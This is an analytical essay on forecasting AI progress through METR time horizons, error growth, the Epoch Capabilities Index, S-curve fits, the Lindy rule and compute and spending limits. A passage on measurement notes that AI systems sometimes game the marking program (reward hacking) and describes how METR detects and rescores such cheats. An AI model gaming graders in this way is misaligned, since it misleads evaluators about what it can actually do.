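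Critics had seen some of the weaknesses in advance. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said the model was overconfident because it used single values for rates that are uncertain and can change. He also correctly expected faster progress in algorithms. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that, despite all the biology, the forecast depended mostly on whether computation would keep getting cheaper, and pointed out that the figure for algorithms had little support.

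His complaint applies most strongly to evolution. Getting from the $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP that trained GPT-3 to evolution's $10^{41}$ would take about 31 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, until the early 2050s. At 10.7-fold growth it would take 17 years, until 2037. Under Alexander's more cautious assumptions, it probably wouldn't happen this century. All three forecasts use the same estimate of evolution's computation and differ only in their assumptions about money, chips and algorithms. Evolution is good evidence that people can build human-level intelligence, but it helps very little in predicting when they will.

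## How a trend is extrapolated and how the error grows with distance

AI's own record should be a better guide to its future than the history of life. From that record, forecasters most often extrapolate the task time horizons estimated by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

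### From timed tasks to a line on a graph

METR started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing financial trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. A computer program marks all the answers.

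To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid skilled professionals to do them and timed their work. It collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times. Systems fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR describes this with a curve,

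$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. If the ratio is five, $\beta$ is about 0.86, and a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

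A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon grows exponentially, and its slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The method therefore doesn't force the points to line up, so it is a real finding that they roughly do.

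In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured many of the models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes these results:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
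| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The series starts with GPT-2, which was released in 2019 and had a horizon of about two seconds. METR didn't measure it again and kept the old estimate.

Two months later METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, lowering its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

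In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

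### Two years ahead and twenty years ahead

The doubling time depends on where the line starts. METR's January table gives three values, from before the March correction:

| Fit starts in | Doubling time (days) | Growth in 2 years | Doublings in 20 years | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 13-fold | 37 | $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 48-fold | 56 | $6.5 \times 10^{16}$ |
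| 2024 | 88.6 | 300-fold | 82 | $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ |

Suppose a forecaster starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes and looks two years ahead, to late 2027. The slowest fit predicts a horizon of about 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks. The fastest predicts about 1,600 hours, or almost ten months of work. People do projects of both lengths, and by the end of 2027 it should be fairly clear which forecast was closer.

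Over twenty years, the same two fits differ by 45 doublings, a factor of about $4 \times 10^{13}$. The slower fit implies tasks that would take a person about 400 million working years, and the faster one implies tasks more than a trillion times as long as the age of the universe.

Neither figure means anything, because a time horizon compares a system with a person doing the same task. A 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year comes to 80,000 hours. The slower fit passes that length in 2033 and the faster one in 2029, after which no single person could finish a task of the projected length. Counting the work of whole teams doesn't solve the problem, because METR doesn't treat work as one long task if people could easily split it up and do the parts in parallel. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. So even if the doublings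 continued until 2045, we couldn't use METR's measure to work out what AI could do that year.

The trend is still uncertain when it is fitted from a single starting year. For the fit that starts in 2023, METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. Forecasts based on the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of about five after two years and nearly eight million after twenty. Forecasting ten times as far ahead multiplies the gap in doublings by ten, which raises the ratio between the forecasts to the tenth power.

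An error in the height of the line matters much less than an error in its slope. Kwa and colleagues note that even if all their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to systems that can do tasks lasting days or weeks. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that delays any milestone by less than two years, however far away it is.

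Researchers mostly keep these extrapolations short. Kwa and colleagues asked when a system would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date could be as early as 2027. The 80% interval accounts for the limited number of tasks and models, but not for future changes in the trend or differences between the test tasks and real work, which they say are the source of most of their uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), on the economics of software, extends METR's line to a horizon of one working year and presents the resulting dates as conditional on the trend continuing.

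The slower fit has already proved too low, even when extrapolated only a short way ahead. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, it implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February.

### Random shocks and an uncertain slope

Forecasters can do better than compare a few fits, because other technologies have much longer records. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), studied how far wrong people should expect to be when they extend an exponential trend. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*,

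$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the drift, or average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shocks are permanent. If a breakthrough makes solar panels unusually cheap one year, the next year's change starts from the lower price, and nothing pulls the price back to the old line.

Someone forecasting $\tau$ years ahead faces two sources of error. One is the future shocks, which add up to a variance of $\tau\sigma^2$. The other is that nobody knows the true drift. A forecaster who averages the changes over $m$ past years gets an estimate with variance $\sigma^2/m$. The forecast repeats the same mistake every year, so after $\tau$ years the mistake is $\tau$ times as large and its variance $\tau^2$ times as large. Together they give

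$$\text{variance of the error} = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

METR's series covers about seven years, so $m = 7$. The bracket is 2.6 for a forecast two years ahead and 77 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 5.5 times as large at twenty years as at two. Most of the variance at two years comes from future shocks, while about three-quarters of it at twenty years comes from not knowing the drift.

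These errors are in logarithms, so the error in the quantity itself is much larger. Suppose the typical yearly shock is half a doubling. Two years ahead, the typical error is 0.8 doublings, or a factor of 1.7. Twenty years ahead, it is 4.4 doublings, or a factor of 21.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory and solar panels. They made forecasts from many past dates, using only the few years of data before each one, and compared them with what happened up to 20 years later. The errors were somewhat larger than the simplest model implied, so they allowed one year's shock to influence the next. With that change, and once they had rescaled the errors for how far ahead each forecast was and how erratic each technology was, the errors of very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution.

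Nobody can run such a test on general AI ability yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond's results are therefore the best available guide to how errors grow, but they come from product costs, and errors may grow differently for a horizon measured in hours of human work.

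The model also assumes that the drift never changes, and METR's data give reason to doubt this. The fit from 2019 has a drift of 1.9 doublings a year, while the fit from 2024 has 4.1. If yearly shocks are about half a doubling, chance alone would rarely shift a two-year average by one doubling a year. So the shocks may be much larger than that, the measurements may exaggerate recent progress, or the drift may really have risen around 2024. If it rose once, it could rise again or fall, and the formula's typical error of 4.4 doublings at twenty years would be far too small, since the two fits differ by 44 doublings over that period.

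METR says an exponential fits its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a *hyperbolic* curve, which rises to infinity at a definite date. It has seen no slowdown that would justify fitting an S-curve. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss questions whether the data can show which curve is right.

### How well METR can measure the latest models

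The newest points on the graph have the most influence on a short fit, and they are the least certain. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January set, only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had human times for just five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for 2025 models. Because the task topics were public, an AI company could raise its result by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

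METR can estimate a system's horizon well only if the system fails a good number of the longer tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so the confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. AI systems sometimes pass a task by exploiting the marking program instead of doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR looks for suspicious attempts by hand, with keyword searches and with language models, and several people then decide how to score them. Suppose a system passes 60% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks, and the reviewers decide that one in six of those passes was a cheat. Its success rate falls to 50% and, with the value of $\beta$ used earlier, the implied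 horizon falls from about 13 hours to 8.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests many other modelling choices that METR could reasonably have made. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Under METR's curve, a capable system should almost never fail very easy tasks. If it does fail a few, the fitted curve becomes flatter and drops to 50% success at a longer task length.

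Other choices had effects of similar size. Changing the formula for the curve changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of up to about 1.5. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, the horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done extremely well on a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

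The lengths of the tasks are uncertain as well. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest therefore tend to be ones whose lengths were overestimated. A rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR stresses that the true effect could be quite different. Almost all of these alternatives stayed inside the original confidence interval, as much because the interval is wide as because the method is reliable.

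An error of 40% in one model's horizon is less than a doubling, and it would hardly matter if it applied to every model equally. But most of these problems affect the strongest models, which are near the limit of the test, and leave the older ones almost unchanged, so they change the slope of the trend line. If a line is drawn from the first model in a two-year record to the last, and the last horizon is twice as high as it should be, the line gains one false doubling every two years. Over twenty years, that adds ten false doublings, which makes the forecast too high by a factor of about 1,000.

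The fit can also err in the other direction. METR excludes models with horizons above 16 hours from its fits, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows the same rule. This is sensible because those measurements are so unreliable, but it removes the models that did best, so the fitted line may be too flat.

Changing the tasks also changes the slope. With METR's original set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, but with the larger set it was 131, though the models were mostly the same. Over twenty years, the shorter doubling time gives a forecast about 3,000 times larger. Kwa and colleagues also tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the times listed for humans to solve the easiest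 SWE-bench problems were too low, which would make the early models look worse and the progress since then look faster.

### What an extra hour means

Even with perfect measurements, the trend would depend on the choice of scale. METR uses a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 counts the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, checked this by using the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty mostly rose steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that could do three-minute tasks therefore needed only a little more ability to do thirty-minute ones, but far more to get from there to five-hour ones.

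Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the version of METR's method they compared it with. The estimates changed most for systems of GPT-4's generation, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Trends fitted to data from 2023 or 2024 onward start with those systems, so part of the rapid growth since then may have occurred because horizons in that range were easy to lengthen.

When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the systems' estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, and rescaled it to match METR's graph, the two were nearly identical, so the progress isn't an illusion created by the conversion. The conversion into hours is less secure, especially beyond 30 hours, where there were no tasks to check it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern. If difficulty again rises little with task length, horizons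 will grow quickly with little real improvement. If it rises steeply, horizons will grow slowly even while systems keep getting better.

The hours also depend on whose time METR counts. Its contractors are skilled but new to each project, and Kwa and colleagues found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. The AI systems' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted. A system with a ten-hour horizon by METR's standard might therefore have a horizon of two hours or less if measured by the time of an employee who knows the code well. Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

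Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the extrapolations imply, and that the gap is growing. According to him, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR's researchers would expect a lower horizon on messy work. Slower growth would be more damaging to their extrapolation, because Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on the tidier and messier tasks in their set. But four months is an even shorter record than METR's, and figures from a single company depend on which tasks its staff choose to give AI as well as on what AI can do.

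### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to measure progress is to combine many existing tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date. They assume that each model $m$ has a single level of capability $C_m$, that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, and that the model's score is

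$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $\alpha_b$ describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both of their tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues extended this trend three years, to October 2028. They warned that progress could slow if computing power grows more slowly, or speed up if AI contributes to research.

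To make the scale easier to interpret, they matched it to METR's results and found that a model's horizon in minutes is roughly $e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$. By this formula, a gain of 0.55 a year doubles the horizon about every four months, though the main text gives five. They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of that interval fit the formula only if a week has 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, they become about 11 and 125, and the central growth rate gives 33. The forecast therefore ranges from under three months of work to about two and a half years, a factor of 11 after three years. If the interval kept widening at the same rate, it would span a factor of about 11 million after twenty years, similar to the spread for METR's fit from 2023.

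The index also shows faster progress since 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to it and found that the slope changed in April 2024, from 0.35 a year to 0.69. This agrees with METR's results, but the two measures are not fully independent because they track many of the same models. Their method also wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

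To check their method, Ho and colleagues imagined a forecaster extending the trend at the start of September 2024. The forecast for a year later would have been slightly too low, because companies introduced reasoning models in the meantime, which work through a problem at length before answering. They chose that date because forecasting was especially difficult then. A small error under those conditions is encouraging, but the test covers only one year.

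Disagreements about the next twenty years look much smaller on the index than in time horizons. Models would improve by nearly seven times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at a rate of 0.35 a year, and by about 13 times that gap at 0.69 a year. These forecasts differ by only a factor of two, but by a factor of about 60 billion when converted into time horizons. The index is easier to extend because its units have no fixed meaning outside the tests. Ho and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what a model even two such gaps better than today's could do, so a forecast of seven or thirteen gaps is of little use for deciding how worried to be.

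### Abilities that don't have a trend yet

Both measures start from things that AI can already do to some extent, so forecasts based on them can be too low as well as too high. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at least passably. But he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks that it can't do yet, which a forecaster who projects only present abilities will miss.

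His main example is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and couldn't do. It doesn't include answering questions, writing programs, doing mathematics or generating images, all prominent abilities by 2025. Someone who extended the trends in that table would have predicted better versions of the systems of 2016 and missed most of what people now use AI for.

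Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made the same mistake in 2024, when he estimated AI's effect on the economy over the next ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that language models could affect, about 20%, by the share of such tasks that would be worth automating, about 23%, to get 4.6% of the economy's tasks. With savings of about 15% on each, output rises by less than 1%. Erdil thinks this estimate is reasonable for somewhat better language models, but not for whatever AI exists in ten years.

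METR's November update includes an example of an ability with no trend to extend. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A success rate of zero can't go on a logarithmic graph, and we can't use it to predict whether the first useful design will come next year or in 2040. METR's earlier horizons came from tasks that a program could mark, so neither weakness at designing tests nor a sudden improvement would have affected the trend much.

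For tasks like these, Erdil recommends reasoning from the human brain, which leads him back to evolution. He assumes that an evolutionary search would take less than $10^{45}$ FLOP to discover a learning method as good as the brain's. This limit is 10,000 times Cotra's figure because he based it on the physical limits to how much computation evolution could have done. He estimates that people had already used between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ FLOP, and assumes that success is equally likely at each factor of ten from there to $10^{45}$. He expects the total used to grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, which would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten and give up to a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% for human-level AI by 2030 because the model may be wrong, but says that the true figure should be higher because engineers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

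This estimate has the weaknesses of the evolution anchor, including the assumption that a search of that size would succeed at all. It also relies on extrapolation, since Erdil gets the 1,000-fold growth in computation by extending a trend to 2030. His criticism of other forecasts is more convincing than his alternative. There may be no trend line for the abilities that would matter most for premise 4, such as running a company or directing a research programme, so the margin of error around METR's line understates how uncertain the AI of the 2040s is.

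## Whether recent AI trends can keep their shape for decades

People who doubt premise 3, that AI will keep its recent pace for decades, often say that today's exponential is the first part of an S-curve. They may be right, but the data so far can hardly settle it.

### Exponentials and S-curves in the same data

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function,

$$S(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}},$$

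where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the early growth rate and $t_0$ is the inflection point, when the curve is halfway to the ceiling and starts to flatten. Long before $t_0$, the curve is almost the same as the exponential $E(t) = K e^{r(t - t_0)}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{S(t)}{E(t)} = 1 - \frac{S(t)}{K}.$$

When the S-curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below the exponential. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower, and at the inflection point it is only one doubling behind. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half its estimated horizon to more than double, so the difference would be hard to detect from one model's result.

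Suppose the horizon is five hours and has been doubling every seven months. An S-curve with a ceiling of 50 hours would now be 10% below the exponential, and one with a ceiling of 500 hours would be 1% below it. Five years later, the two S-curves would be at about 49 and 400 hours, and the exponential would be at 1,900.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

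One likely reason for the disagreement is that the two teams minimised different kinds of error. METR used a logarithmic scale, on which missing by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. For the single S-curve, Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. GPT-2's horizon is so short that missing it by a factor of ten adds almost nothing to the total error, so their fit depends almost entirely on the last few models.

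They also proposed a model with two components. One is the base model, which improves with more training data and larger networks. The other is reasoning, which developers have trained into models since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The horizon $h$ of a model released on date $d$ is

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d) \, \bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(d)\bigr),$$

where $b$ and $r$ are S-curves for the base model and for reasoning, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. For models without reasoning, $r$ is zero. The fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

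On this account, reasoning arrived just as base models were levelling off and kept the overall trend going. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves that take off one after another can look roughly exponential until the last one flattens. Further exponential growth would then need another invention as important as reasoning. Their proof uses a simplified product whose growth rate only falls, but the growth METR measured sped up around 2024. Growth in the fitted model can speed up, because reasoning contributes almost nothing at first and then a great deal.

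The two-component model had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential and 27 for the single S-curve. Ge and colleagues warn that these figures aren't a fair comparison, because they tested each curve on the data used to fit it, their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and the fits minimised different errors. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say that nobody can, in general, validate forecasts far outside the data. They aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are.

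Later models fit the single S-curve poorly. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day as the paper, "effectively debunking" it. METR's data mostly support this. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which here is June 2025. The models released just before and after that date, o3 and GPT-5, have horizons of 121 and 214 minutes in METR's January table, so the curve should level off at roughly four to seven hours. This range is approximate because Ge and colleagues used an earlier version of METR's data. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, though its confidence interval extends down to five, and an early Claude Mythos Preview reached a longer horizon still.

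The two-component model is harder to dismiss. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so results from AI models released before then can't show which forecast is right about later progress. By July, METR's measurements had become unreliable for the best AI models. METR's November update still found exponential improvement in some abilities, which is evidence against a general plateau, but other abilities could still have plateaued.

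### What the Lindy rule implies for twenty years

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander puts the Wharton paper at the top of a mock hall of fame for people who predicted a plateau too early, ahead of official forecasters of solar power and birth rates. He accepts that every exponential ends, but points out that we can't infer from this when one will end. He argues that the best way to find out is to understand what drives the trend. A forecaster who doesn't understand it should use the *Lindy rule*, by which the trend will, at the median, last about as long again as it already has.

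The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted $t$ years so far and will last $T$ years in total. The fraction $t/T$ is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least another $s$ years if $T$ is at least $t + s$, which means that $t/T$ is at most $t/(t+s)$. So

$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t + s}.$$

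Alexander dates the trend from 2019, so it has lasted seven years. The chance that it ends within two years is $1 - 7/9$, or 22%, as he says, but he doesn't calculate the chances for the longer periods that premise 3 requires. By the same rule, the trend has a 7/27, or 26%, chance of lasting another 20 years and a 7/37, or 19%, chance of lasting another 30. The trend is therefore unlikely to last for decades under the same rule he uses to defend a short extrapolation.

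Alexander's main point still holds. If horizons kept doubling every seven months for seven more years, they would grow about 4,000-fold, from 12 hours to roughly 25 years of full-time work. Under the rule, the trend has even odds of lasting that long, so worry about powerful AI doesn't depend on the trend lasting for decades.

The result also depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander mentions 2017 as an alternative, and a historian of neural networks might prefer AlexNet in 2012. He also says the clock should start when the trend last changed shape, and both METR's horizons and Epoch's index suggest that progress sped up around 2024. As of 2026, the rule gives:

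| Trend starts in | Ends within 2 years | Lasts another 20 | Lasts another 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 13% | 41% | 32% |
| 2017 | 18% | 31% | 23% |
| 2019 | 22% | 26% | 19% |
| 2024 | 50% | 9% | 6% |

None of these dates makes the trend more likely than not to last another 20 years, because that would require the trend to be at least 20 years old already.

Alexander calls his assumption a Pareto distribution and admits he isn't sure what it means for AI. It implies that the longer a trend has lasted, the less likely it is to end in the next year. The chance is about one in eight for a seven-year-old trend, but only about one in 28 at 27 years. That is reasonable for a book that people have kept reading for centuries. But a trend that needs a growing share of a limited resource should become more likely to end as it ages. Even if the yearly risk stayed constant, with the same median of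 seven more years, a seven-year-old trend's chance of lasting another 20 years would fall from 26% to 14%, and of lasting another 30 from 19% to 5%.

The assumption that we are observing AI's trend at a random moment is doubtful too, since people started studying the trend because it had become dramatic. The rule also doesn't show whether the trend will slow down or speed up, because either change in its shape would count as an "end" in this sense.

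### How long the inputs can keep growing

We know something about what drives AI progress. Developers have used more computing power every year, spent more money on it, used more electricity to run it, and improved their data and algorithms. Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Some of the dates are simple extrapolations, explained after the table.

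| Input | Recent growth | Nearest known limit | When it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of leading developers | About 4-fold a year | The world's supply of AI chips | About 2028 to 2030 |
| Spending on chips and data centres | About 70% a year | Companies' own cash, then the size of the economy | Cash in 2026, the economy in the early 2030s |
| Electrical power, for OpenAI | About 3-fold a year | The supply of electricity | By about 2030 |
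| Data | No good estimate | The stock of public human-written text | 2026 to 2032, but its effect is disputed |
| Algorithms | 3- to 10-fold a year | Growth in research staff and computing power | No separate date |

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) finds that American capacity also more than tripled in each of those years. OpenAI and Anthropic could outpace the rest of the world because they started with only 15 to 20% of its working AI chips. A 20% share growing by a third every year would double in two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After that, the two companies couldn't grow much faster than the world's total supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year, and calls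 it unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

Some of the growth in training runs came from making them longer. Around 2025, two Epoch AI researchers, Sevilla and Edelman, explained that this couldn't continue, because a company that trains for much more than half a year delays its product, and the chips and methods it started with go out of date. They estimated that without longer runs, computation per run would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year instead of five. Larger data centres also take longer to plan and build, so in September 2025 Epoch AI already expected a slowdown.

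Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that researchers improve algorithms mainly by running experiments, which need computing power as well. If both relationships follow power laws, then

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = c \cdot g_{\text{compute}},$$

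where each $g$ is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale and $c$ is a constant. Halving the growth of computing power therefore halves the growth of horizons. For OpenAI's models from 2018 to 2025, the two grew at nearly the same rate, so $c$ is close to 1.

The team then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, systems that complete one-month tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress happens after the slowdown.

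Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Horizons increased with computation roughly as predicted, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call this limited evidence. Their forecast also starts from METR's older estimate that horizons double every seven months, though recent models have improved faster, and it assumes that AI researchers could not make up for scarce chips.

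Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle own most of the largest data centres. Their capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) has grown by about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their ordinary business has grown by 23%. Epoch AI extended both trends and found that the companies' combined capital expenditure would overtake this cash around the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would as a group have to borrow, issue shares or use up savings to keep increasing their investment at that rate.

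The crossing happened on schedule. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies other than Oracle had over $210 billion in capital expenditure that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. A Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, reports that the same four invested $497 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $498 billion from operations.

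Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, and that only Microsoft still had cash left over. A year earlier, the first three had a combined surplus of $36 billion.

These companies can keep spending after they run out of spare cash because they are profitable and lenders trust them. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, the five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to invest $1,163 billion in 2027. But investors can change their minds, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after it reported its results.

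The size of the economy sets a harder limit. Epoch puts all AI capital expenditure in 2026 at almost a trillion dollars, close to 1% of what the world produces. If spending grows by 70% a year and world output by 5% in money terms, spending's share of output after $n$ years is

$$1\% \times \left(\frac{1.70}{1.05}\right)^n.$$

If the trend continued, spending on AI would reach 10% of world output in about 2031, 100% in about 2036, and about 150 times world output by 2046. Cheaper chips could not sustain this trend, because it is a trend in spending rather than in the number of chips.

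Even if AI makes the economy grow much faster, growth would have to reach about 35% a year for 20 years just for AI spending to equal, rather than exceed, everything produced in 2046. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives who expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years. Even if those forecasts are far too low, growth could still fall well short of 35% a year.

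Suppose instead that AI spending takes 20 years to rise from 1% to 10% of world output. Spending could then grow by only about 18% a year. Epoch estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective annually, so computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, horizons would double about every 20 months instead of every seven months. Over 20 years they would still become about 5,000 times longer, compared with 20 billion times under the old trend.

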